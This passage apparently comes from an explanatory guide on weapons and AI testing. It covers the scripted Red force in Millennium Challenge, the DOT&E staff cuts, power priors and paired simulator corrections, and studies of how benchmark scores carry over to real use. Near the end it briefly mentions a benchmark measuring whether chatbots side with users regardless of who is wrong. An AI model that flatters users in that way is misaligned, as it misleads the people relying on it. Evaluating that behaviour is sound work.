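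Kernan replied for the organisers at a press briefing, the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), saying that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Congress had required both live and simulated forces, the armed services were running their own experiments, and Kernan did not want to waste the troops' training time. He denied that anyone had decided the results in advance. But U.S. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report, as quoted by Zenko, that controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". In the same report, it called the event its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far.

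Kernan had good reason to refloat the simulated fleet, since stopping in the first days would have wasted weeks of work for thousands of people. He also gave reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have fared as badly. The real ships had to stay in approved lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet was within sight of the shore instead of over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

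Blue's later victory is still not good evidence for the concepts, because its enemy no longer made its own decisions. The most informative result came before the refloating. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments and could see both sides' plans, said that Blue's staff, using the new intelligence method, had no idea that Red was about to strike. That failure had nothing to do with where the ships were or whether their defences worked.

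Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air component in the same event, said that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*. But on July 29 controllers had told Red's units to switch on radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes", according to Van Riper's report. Blue had already destroyed some air defences by then, so Hobbins may have been partly right, but a reader would need the date of each strike to know.

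Reports of other exercises may refer to such interventions only as "setting conditions" or "meeting training objectives". A reader should find out when the controllers first stepped in, and judge the results before and after that point separately.

### Safety limits

Safety rules can make a system look worse or better than it is. In Millennium Challenge, the shipping lanes put Blue at a disadvantage, while the ban on shooting at transport aircraft helped it. In the X-62A dogfights, the separation limit kept the AI agents from trying their closest shots.

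Safety pilots and range officers also stop some runs early. Suppose a system makes 20 attempts, safety staff stop four, and 14 of the other 16 succeed. The maker can report an 88% success rate for "completed runs". If all 20 runs had finished, the rate would have been between 70%, if all four stopped runs had failed, and 90%, if all four had succeeded. The lower figure is probably closer, because people usually stop a run when the system does something alarming.

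When weapons are simulated, a computer or an umpire decides what they hit, using assumptions that may be generous. In a 2001 war game, controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. In Millennium Challenge, Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had, even if deliveries had come early. If a report counts "simulated kills", the reader needs to know the assumed chance of a hit and the stock of ammunition.

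Some limits could be looser for uncrewed systems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to account for autonomous systems, because they involve a different risk to human life than crewed systems do. This would let testers push a machine closer to failure. They would still have to protect people nearby, such as the captain whose support boat capsized off California.

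### Records and publication

Observers should record what happened, what the controllers ruled and every human intervention, with its cause. Collecting a lot of data does not make up for leaving these out. Kernan had about 200 people analysing Millennium Challenge and said they were overwhelmed, but no analysis could show what Red would have done if left alone.

The public record of exercises will be too favourable even if everyone acts in good faith, because a military has good reason to hide a weakness from its enemies and much less reason to hide a success. Favourable news also tends to come out sooner. Kernan announced promising results a month after Millennium Challenge ended, but the final report did not become public until 2010. Van Riper's report did not come out until 2024, 11 years after a researcher requested it and after five agencies had reviewed it, according to the National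 Security Archive (2024).

### The Pentagon's test office

An outside evaluator can prevent many of these problems. For major American weapons, DOT&E does this job by overseeing the armed services' operational tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The president nominates its director, and the Senate confirms the choice. DOT&E sent leaders its F-35 results in early 2024, in time to inform the decision on full-rate production.

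The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing AI. Testers must keep test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training. This should expose problems like those Maven had in snow. Testers must also document unexpected behaviour, and evaluate how often a system does something unintended and how well its users can predict its actions.

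But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, such as the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, or to generative AI, such as a language model in a command post. The office considered test procedures for both too immature. The Department of Defense (2025) has since issued a guidebook on autonomous systems, but it is for developmental testing.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. The staff would fall from 94 to 46, according to Military Times (2025). Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support and put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s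 Independent Test Office* (2025).

There is a reasonable case for a smaller DOT&E. Troops who wait for a better weapon have to fight with the old one, and the services already have their own operational testers. DOT&E reports on weapons but does not decide whether they go into production, so a sceptic can ask what the extra scrutiny achieves. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026.

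The case against rests mainly on workload and expertise. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the list of programmes under oversight fell only from 265 to 173, so the load rose from about two programmes per post to nearly six. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee programmes in fields they did not know, and the end of a support contract cut off access to test data for about two months. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster buying route. Staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid testing.

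Much of this evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in a larger office, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that was missed because of the cuts. But such a case could take years to appear, and there are now fewer people to find it.

Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts might speed up fielding but feared the loss of independent scrutiny. Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) cites sources who said the office lost staff partly because it planned to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield, as was its job.

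DOT&E still has its legal duties, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for them. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its staff could handle the work. On July 30 it removed the links to 25 years of public annual reports, which the Pentagon described as a security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still on the Pentagon's website on August 17 and republished them. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

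A buyer can no longer rely much on the absence of a critical DOT&E report, and may want to check whether the system was on the oversight list.

### Whether to score exercises

Many organisers think exercises are for learning and that scores hinder it. Crews who expect a grade avoid risky tactics, and organisers who expect one choose easier scenarios. Cash said his team was there "to learn and discover" and that he wanted concepts to fail so he could find out why. Bell's experience supports this view. After losing his fleet, he began to advocate red teams and, by his own estimate, set up at least 20 of them. Zenko calls the exercise corrupted but concludes that it was highly useful.

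The objection to unscored events is that they can help sell a system but can hardly count against it. Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002) reports that Kernan recommended several systems for "immediate investment" after Millennium Challenge. But he put forward only two of the four main concepts and said the others needed more work.

One of his recommendations was reasonable even without a score. With a $500,000 communications system, a commander in a transport aircraft planned with more than 400 people and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. The scripted enemy does little to weaken that evidence, unless a real enemy would have jammed the link. But one trip doesn't show how often the system works, and claims about winning a war faster have to be tested against an enemy who is free to resist.

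Organisers can use one exercise for both experiment and testing by scoring the equipment instead of the people. They could leave most of the event for free experiment, then freeze the software, publish a pass mark and have outsiders score a fixed number of runs. The scored runs take up scarce field time. If the organisers can't spare it, they should not use the event to justify a purchase.

### A press release, marked up

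Here is an invented announcement about an invented robot scout:

> The Tern scout vehicle exceeded expectations at Exercise Dry Lake. Working with soldiers and company engineers, Tern found the enemy in 12 of 13 completed missions against a realistic opposing force. On Thursday, visiting generals watched it locate a hidden tank. "Tern is ready," said the programme manager.

| Wording | Question | What to ask the programme office |
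|---|---|---|
| "said the programme manager" | Who ran it? | Did anyone outside the programme score the missions? |
| "exceeded expectations" | What counted as failure? | What were the expectations, and who wrote them down beforehand? |
| "12 of 13 completed missions" | How many attempts? | How many missions began, and why did the others stop? |
| "soldiers and company engineers" | Who operated it? | Who had the controls, and who did the repairs? |
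| "realistic opposing force" | What could the opponent do? | Could it move, hide, jam the radio and shoot back? |
| "found the enemy" | What did observers record? | How many false alarms and human interventions were there? |
| "On Thursday" | What did they publish? | What happened on the other days? |

Even taken at face value, 12 successes in 13 independent missions show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 68%. Suppose the programme office admits that 20 missions began, that safety staff stopped four and that Tern broke down in three. If the buyer counts all seven as failures, the record is 12 successes in 20, which supports a rate of at least about 39%. Tern may still deserve a proper trial, but the buyer has no good reason yet to believe it is ready.

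## Combining simulated, bench and field results in one estimate

A proper trial of the Tern scout might include 40 field missions, while the scout's maker could simulate 1,000 missions overnight at almost no cost. Suppose 32 of the 40 field missions succeed (80%) and 950 of the 1,000 simulated missions succeed (95%). The buyer wants a single estimate of how often Tern will succeed in use and hopes the simulated missions will make it more precise.

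Adding the counts is wrong because the simulated missions measure how often Tern succeeds in the simulator. Together, the counts give 982 successes in 1,040 missions, or 94%, with a 95% interval of 93% to 96%. That interval lies entirely above the one from the field missions alone, which is about 68% to 92%. If the maker simulates another 10,000 missions, the combined rate will move closer to 95% and the interval will shrink, however Tern performs in the field. A sound method has to allow for the simulator's error, whose size nobody knows beforehand.

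### Discounting the laboratory results

In a Bayesian calculation, a tester can use laboratory results as the starting belief, or prior, and then update it with field results. To allow for the difference between the settings, the tester counts each laboratory run as only a fraction, a, of a field run. Statisticians call this a power prior. The fraction ranges from 0, which ignores the earlier data, to 1, which pools it completely, as *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) explains. For results that are either successes or failures, the estimate is approximately

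(a·s₀ + s) / (a·n₀ + n)

where s₀ of the n₀ laboratory runs succeeded and s of the n field runs did. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* applies the same discount to a pilot trial of a medical device.

| Value of a | Field missions that the 1,000 simulations count as | Estimate for Tern | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 68–92% |
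| 0.02 | 20 | 85% | 76–94% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 91% | 86–96% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 94% | 93–96% |

A buyer who requires an estimated success rate of at least 90% would accept Tern if the discount a is 0.1 and reject it if a is 0.02. Because the choice of a can change the buyer's decision, the tester should fix it before seeing the field results and also report the estimate for several other values. The best basis for choosing a is how well the same simulator predicted the performance of earlier systems.

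Some medical researchers set the discount by how well the simulated and real results agree. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a method in which virtual patients count for more as agreement improves, up to a preset maximum. The method treats predicting too many failures as less of a problem than predicting too few. *Bayesian Augmented Clinical Trials in TB Therapeutic Vaccination* uses a similar rule for simulated vaccine recipients. Such a rule would give Tern's simulator very little weight, because 95% is far from 80%. But the rule compares averages, and an average from 40 missions could easily be 12 points off, so a poor simulator may agree with it by luck.

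Analysts can also estimate *a* from the data along with the other parameters. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this approach is cautious. As data accumulate, *a* approaches 0 if the two sources conflict, but it does not converge to 1 even if they agree.

Bench results have a narrower use because a bench test usually covers only one part of a system. If the motor that raises Tern's camera failed twice in 1,000 lifts on a stand, the tester can use that record to build a prior for motor failures and estimate missed targets from the field data. The tester should still give the motor's record less than full weight, because there was no dust on the stand. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, note that the same approach can also use expert judgement and the records of similar systems.

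### The Stryker vehicles

An army that has tested several related vehicles in two settings can estimate the difference between the settings instead of assuming one. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues did this in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* (2015) for the Stryker, a family of wheeled armoured vehicles that the US Army tested in 2003. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service.

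| Test phase | Miles | System aborts | Miles per abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 192,793 | 131 | 1,472 |
| Operational | 66,749 | 68 | 982 |
| Both added together | 259,542 | 199 | 1,304 |

The pooled results suggest that the family comfortably met the requirement. The operational test alone puts it just short of the requirement, with an interval of 774 to 1,264 miles. Developmental testers drove almost three times as far, so their results dominate the pooled estimate, but the two-week operational test was closer to real use.

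Dickinson and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, in which each type of vehicle has its own reliability but the types resemble one another because they share a chassis. One multiplier, δ, converts between the phases for every type:

mean miles between aborts in operational testing = δ × mean miles in developmental testing

The estimate of δ is 0.83, a drop of 17%, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.26. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 47% drop to a 26% gain.

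| Vehicle | Aborts in operational testing | Miles per abort, operational test only | Miles per abort, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's | 1 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751–7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Engineer squad | 13 | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |

The model clearly helps with the commander's vehicle. The figure of 8,494 miles was not credible, since no commander's vehicle went much beyond 2,000 miles in the operational test and the type had averaged about 2,200 miles per abort in developmental testing. The medical vehicle has no developmental test record, and its estimate comes almost entirely from the other types. This is reasonable if it breaks down in the same ways they do.

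The engineer vehicle shows the problem with using a single multiplier. Its miles per abort fell 60% between the phases, from 717 to 290, but the model applies roughly the same 17% drop to every vehicle type. The resulting estimate of 608 miles is above the upper end of the interval from the operational test. The infantry carrier's estimate rises from below the requirement to above it. Part of both increases may come from the model's different failure curve, which lets the risk of an abort change with mileage. Before relying on these figures, a buyer should ask for results with a separate multiplier for each type.

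Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, give another example of an assumption affecting the answer. They invented a family of four vehicles that went through three test phases, with repairs in between. Their model assumed that repairs always improve reliability, and it showed improvement in all four vehicles, while the ordinary analysis showed improvement in only two. They write that the assumption is optional and that analysts will need to check how much it influences the results.

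The Stryker model gained precision because it covered several vehicles. Tern is a single system, so a multiplier estimated from its 40 field missions would account for the whole difference between 95% and 80%, and the simulations would add nothing to the estimate.

### Correcting the simulator with paired runs

The buyer can learn more about the simulator's error by repeating the field missions in simulation. For each of the 40, engineers enter the same route, weather and target positions, and note whether the simulated Tern succeeds. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0,

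estimate = mean of the simulated runs + mean of (field result − simulated result) over the pairs

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for machine learning predictions and notes that, for averages, it is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. If the simulator is too optimistic on average, the first term is too high by the same amount, and the second term subtracts it. The method needs no assumption about how good the simulator is. But the pairs must be a random sample from the same mix of missions as the other simulated runs, so the organisers cannot choose the 40 pairs for convenience.

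Suppose that Tern succeeds both in the field and in simulation in 31 of the pairs, only in simulation in 6, only in the field in 1, and in neither in 2. The average difference is (1 − 6)/40, or −12.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 95% − 12.5% = 82.5%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V_d/n + V_s/N)

where V_d is the variance of the differences over the n pairs and V_s is the variance of the N simulated results. Here V_d is 0.159 and V_s is 0.0475, so the interval runs from about 70% to 95%. That is no tighter than the interval from the field missions alone. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 differences, and simulating a million more missions would not reduce it.

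Other simulators could do better or worse with the same 40 field missions, as this table shows.

| Simulator's average | Both succeed | Simulation only | Field only | Neither | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 82.5% | 70–95% |
| 85% | 32 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 80% | 73–87% |
| 80% | 26 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 80% | 63–97% |

The simulator that averages 85% predicts six of the eight field failures and never predicts a failure that doesn't happen. Without it, the buyer would need about 120 field missions to get an interval that narrow. The simulator that averages 80% matches the field average, but it predicts only two of the eight failures and adds six false ones, so using it widens the interval. A simulator helps when it predicts which individual runs will fail, and a matching average is not enough.

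These intervals are approximate, and too narrow when there are few disagreements. If all 40 pairs agreed, V_d would be zero and the formula would include no uncertainty from the correction. But the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 7% of missions, by the earlier zero-failure calculation.

### How well a simulator has to predict

A common measure of how well simulated and real results match is the correlation, r, which is 1 when they rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, put a weight on the simulated results so that a poor simulator counts for less. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is the variance from the field runs alone multiplied by

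1 − r² × N/(N + n)

The gain depends on the square of the correlation between simulated and field results, so a mediocre simulator helps little. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of field runs needed by at most 25%, while 0.9 reduces it by up to 81%. For Tern, the correlation is about 0.33 for the simulator that averages 95% and 0.84 for the one that averages 85%.

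Luo and colleagues tried the method on a self-driving car and a four-legged robot. For the car, they had 138 real intersection scenes with simulated counterparts and 781 further simulations. The correlation between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real scenes alone. The simulator had rebuilt logged drives and ran the same driving software as the car, so the match might be worse for a new version that behaves differently. For the robot, they measured how closely it followed commanded speeds. The correlation over 200 real and simulated pairs was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 0.3%.

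They then trained a small model to predict the robot's real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. But they could not reuse the 50 training pairs in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

The best weight is also unknown, and estimating it from a few pairs adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs, before the weighted method improves on field data alone. With 40 pairs, that threshold is about 0.16. If testers use the same pairs to choose the weight and to make the estimate, their intervals also tend to be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled samples, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did. Splitting the pairs into halves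 avoids this problem but raises the threshold for 40 pairs to about 0.24.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied paired correction to a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and used intervals that are valid even for small samples. With 60 pairs and correlations of about 0.70 and 0.59 between real and simulated scores, the method saved 20% to 25% or more of the real trials. Where the correlation was 0.59, the average scores were almost identical, 0.825 in reality and 0.820 in simulation, so the averages greatly overstated how well the simulator predicted single attempts.

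When the same team left out the hardest starting position, the arm scored 0.98 in real trials, the correlation fell to −0.05, and simulation saved no real-world testing. The arm rarely failed, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. This is a problem when assessing any very reliable system, because 60 pairs may contain too few failures to show whether the simulator can predict them. Luo and colleagues also caution that their method estimates average performance and may not capture what matters most for safety.

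Another weakness of the arm experiments was that the extra simulated objects came from an online library, not from the collection used in the real trials. In the case with the 0.59 correlation, the simulated arm scored 0.77 on the library objects and 0.82 on copies of the real ones. The library objects were probably harder, so the corrected estimate partly describes a different mix of objects.

### What recent robot studies have measured

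Most recent robotics studies test whether a simulator ranks competing policies correctly. A policy is the software that turns a robot's camera images into movements. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on each of two tasks, both in a real scene and in a simulated reconstruction of it. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four settings and counted safety violations as well as successes. *X2Real* (2026) tested a policy trained without simulated data. The table shows their results next to those for individual runs.

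| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, car | 138 individual scenes | 0.995 |
| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 individual runs | 0.07 |
| Badithela and colleagues, robot arm | 60 pairs in each of three cases | 0.70, 0.59 and −0.05 |
| *DREAM* | Average success of 3 policies on each of two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *MANIGUARD*, success | 12 averages | 0.91 |
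| *MANIGUARD*, safety violations | 12 averages | 0.09 |
| *X2Real* | Average success on different tasks | 0.96 on general tasks, 0.84 overall |

A high correlation between average success rates in simulation and in reality is weak evidence that the simulator can predict individual runs. If three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in both settings, the correlation is perfect even if the simulator cannot predict which runs will fail. Matching averages are enough for choosing a policy, but paired correction needs a simulator that predicts individual runs.

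Small samples also make some of these figures look stronger than they are. If simulated and real success were unrelated, three policies would still show a correlation of 0.98 or more about one time in 16. Luck is a less likely explanation for *DREAM*'s result because it covers two tasks, but only slightly less likely if the tasks are similar. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because four methods on one task give unstable statistics. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

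A correlation is also unaffected by a constant error. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator. The model ranked eight policies accurately over 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but it also underestimated their success rates. Researchers can correct such an error if it stays about the same for new policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives the more useful figure for a buyer, an average gap of 2.41 percentage points between predicted and real success rates.

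Many of these studies also report the "mean maximum rank violation". For each policy, they find the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average those gaps. This penalises a simulator more for reversing two policies that are far apart in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that reversing two nearly equal policies is a less serious mistake.

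The most important result for reliability in *MANIGUARD* is that the simulator predicted success well but safety violations hardly at all. Testers therefore have to validate a simulator separately for each kind of failure they care about. The simulation still reproduced one fault, in which a policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object, so simulation can help testers find a fault even when it can't show how often the fault will occur.

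*X2Real* describes the opposite problem, in which the success rates were fairly close but the behaviour differed. On a task with a bowl and a spoon, the real robot succeeded every time and placed the spoon on the first try. The simulated robot succeeded 80% of the time, often after several attempts. A tester who compared only success rates would miss this difference. On precision tasks, where a failed attempt matters more, the same policy did badly in simulation.

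### Repairing the simulator with field data

Field results can also improve the simulator itself. Military testers use a model-test-model cycle, in which modellers simulate the planned field test, collect data during the test, and adjust the simulator until its results match. They then try to convince the testers that it reproduces the field well enough. Wikipedia's *Model-Test-Model* adds a planning phase at the start. The first simulation is valuable because it commits the modellers to a prediction before the test. The monitoring software that Have Remy tried on the X-62A made a similar comparison during flight.

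Modellers risk fitting the simulator only to the conditions they have seen. Suppose Tern's simulator leaves out dust, and the 40 field missions took place in a dusty week. Engineers could shorten the simulated camera's range until the success rate falls to 80%. The simulator would then underestimate success on clear days and overestimate it in a dust storm, when the real camera sees almost nothing. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* warns that calibration cannot fix a model that lacks a vital principle, because one error just compensates for another. Even a good model is less accurate at untested settings.

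The FHWA, the US highway agency, separates calibration, in which analysts adjust a traffic model to match field data, from validation, in which they test the adjusted model on different data. Tern's engineers could likewise adjust the simulator using 25 of the pairs and check it on the other 15, ideally from another site or season. Only the 15 should go into the paired correction, because the engineers have already made the simulator agree with the other 25, so including them would make the interval too narrow.

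This safeguard fails where the military most needs simulation. According to the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), operational testers commonly turn to simulation when a full live test would be unsafe, infeasible or too expensive. Nobody can run pairs in those conditions. IDA (2015), a research institute that works for the Pentagon, reports that the US Navy, for example, judges how well ships defend themselves by combining live tests on a crewed ship and a remote-controlled one with a model that extends the results to other threats. IDA adds that operational testers often have little data for validating such models.

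How far a model can safely extend the results depends on the physics. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) expresses doubt that simulating an anti-tank weapon's damage to its target would be informative, because predicting what a fast piece of metal does to a tank is so complicated. If a model has to go beyond the tested conditions, the tester should report that part of the estimate separately, so that the buyer can see how much rests on the model alone.

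The field missions are still usable after the engineers repair the simulator. They can rerun all 40 in the repaired simulator in minutes and use the ones they held back to check whether its predictions have improved. If they change Tern's own software, though, they will need new field missions.

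## How well benchmark scores predict what AI models do in use

Companies that build general AI models, the kind that write, program and answer questions, replace them every few months, so field results are often out of date by the time they are published. Buyers rely heavily on benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a laboratory test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, and most benchmarks leave out the person who will use the model. Researchers have begun to measure how much this matters. Models usually do worse in use than on the test, by anywhere from a few percentage points to about 60, but sometimes they do better.

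### Programmers with and without AI

Laboratory experiments had suggested that AI tools make programmers much faster. One found a 56% speed-up when programmers used AI to build a very basic web server, and another found a speed-up of 21%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) doubted that such results would carry over to ordinary work, because the tasks were self-contained and the web server probably resembled a lot of the text that models learn from.

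The researchers worked at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their makers, and they ran a trial on real work. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The measure was

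change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without it) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so one that took an hour without it took about 71 minutes with it. The developers had forecast a 24% time saving, and outside specialists in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20%, so a buyer who relied on a survey of them would have wrongly concluded that AI sped up their work.

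The design addresses several problems that make field results unreliable. The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not save the easy ones for AI. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so one fast programmer could not skew the comparison. Earlier field experiments had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or numbers of submissions, which AI can raise by writing longer code that does the same job.

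The trial still covered a narrow part of the operational profile. The developers worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Only 44% had used the code editor Cursor before, though most chose it for the AI tasks. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that the result does not mean AI tools are useless in other settings.

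The first trial is also weak evidence about current tools, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a task while the programmer does something else. METR (2026) published the results in February.

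| Developers | When the trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the size of the effect. The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because the coin flip might force them to work without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

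An invented example shows how much this can hide. A developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.6 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial finds a saving of 20%. Over all ten, the saving is 70%. (Whether 70% is the right figure is arguable, since without AI the developer might never have attempted the two big tasks.)

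METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit, because the people and tasks that benefit most stayed out of the trial. If so, AI tools do better in use than they did in the trial. METR's belief that developers are now faster also draws on conversations with them, which are weak evidence because developers in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points. But the missing tasks would tend to make any gain look smaller, so the change from slower to faster among returning developers is believable. The current leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out months after METR published, so neither trial measured how much time they save.

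### Medical advice with a person in between

The largest gap between test scores and results with users comes from medicine. Bean and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study in which about 1,300 people worked with ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some had help from either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

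When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right next step 56% of the time, compared with at most about 44% for people using them.

When a person uses the model, success also depends on whether they report the symptoms that matter, understand the reply and pick the right suggestion out of several. If each of those three steps worked 71% of the time, that alone would lower a 95% success rate to 34%. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients in place of people, but those conversations did not predict the failures either.

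The participants were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms, so the study still differs from real use. A frightened person might describe symptoms more carefully, or much less. All three models are also old, and a newer one may ask better questions. The 60-point gap may no longer hold, but a high score on medical questions is not evidence that it has closed.

Developers can try to close the gap between benchmark scores and behaviour in use without changing the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical services built on one model. One passes the user's question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Both services would get the same score on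 a benchmark that tests only the model, although they would give a patient different advice.

The added instructions may work with one model and fail with another. The same researchers compared 180 transcripts from three leading models under four sets of instructions. Telling the models to help the user check the answer raised one model's score on that behavior to the maximum and had no effect on another's. A hospital that switches models therefore has to test the whole service again, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark.

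### One model, two ways in

Testers usually send benchmark questions directly to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate with each other. Most people instead use a chatbot on a website or in an app, such as ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users. Companies add hidden instructions, filters and other software to these chatbots.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how the software that a chatbot adds to a model changes its benchmark scores. They put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the chatbot. To reduce the chance that the company updated the model in between, they sent both copies of each question within seconds of each other. They ran every question five times,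 each time in a new chat, and turned off memory and, where they could, web search.

The chatbots scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than the API, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 points. For a model that is right 95% of the time through the API, a 3.4-point drop would mean about two-thirds more errors. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the average gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent when asked the same question again.

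Some individual differences are much larger than the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower as a chatbot on a test of whether a model sides with the user regardless of who is in the wrong. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading.

Some models scored higher as chatbots than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant got 91.5% through the API and 93.9% as a chatbot. The difference was only about five questions in 200, but it reversed the model's ranking against GPT-5.4 Thinking. Haiku also gained about two points on WinoGrande as a chatbot and moved just ahead of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had led it by five points through the API.

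A model's rank matters more than its score to a buyer choosing between models. The correlation between the API and chatbot rankings averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks but varied widely.

| Benchmark | Range of the seven scores | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | About 92–96% | 0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge across many fields) | About 12–63% | 0.96 |

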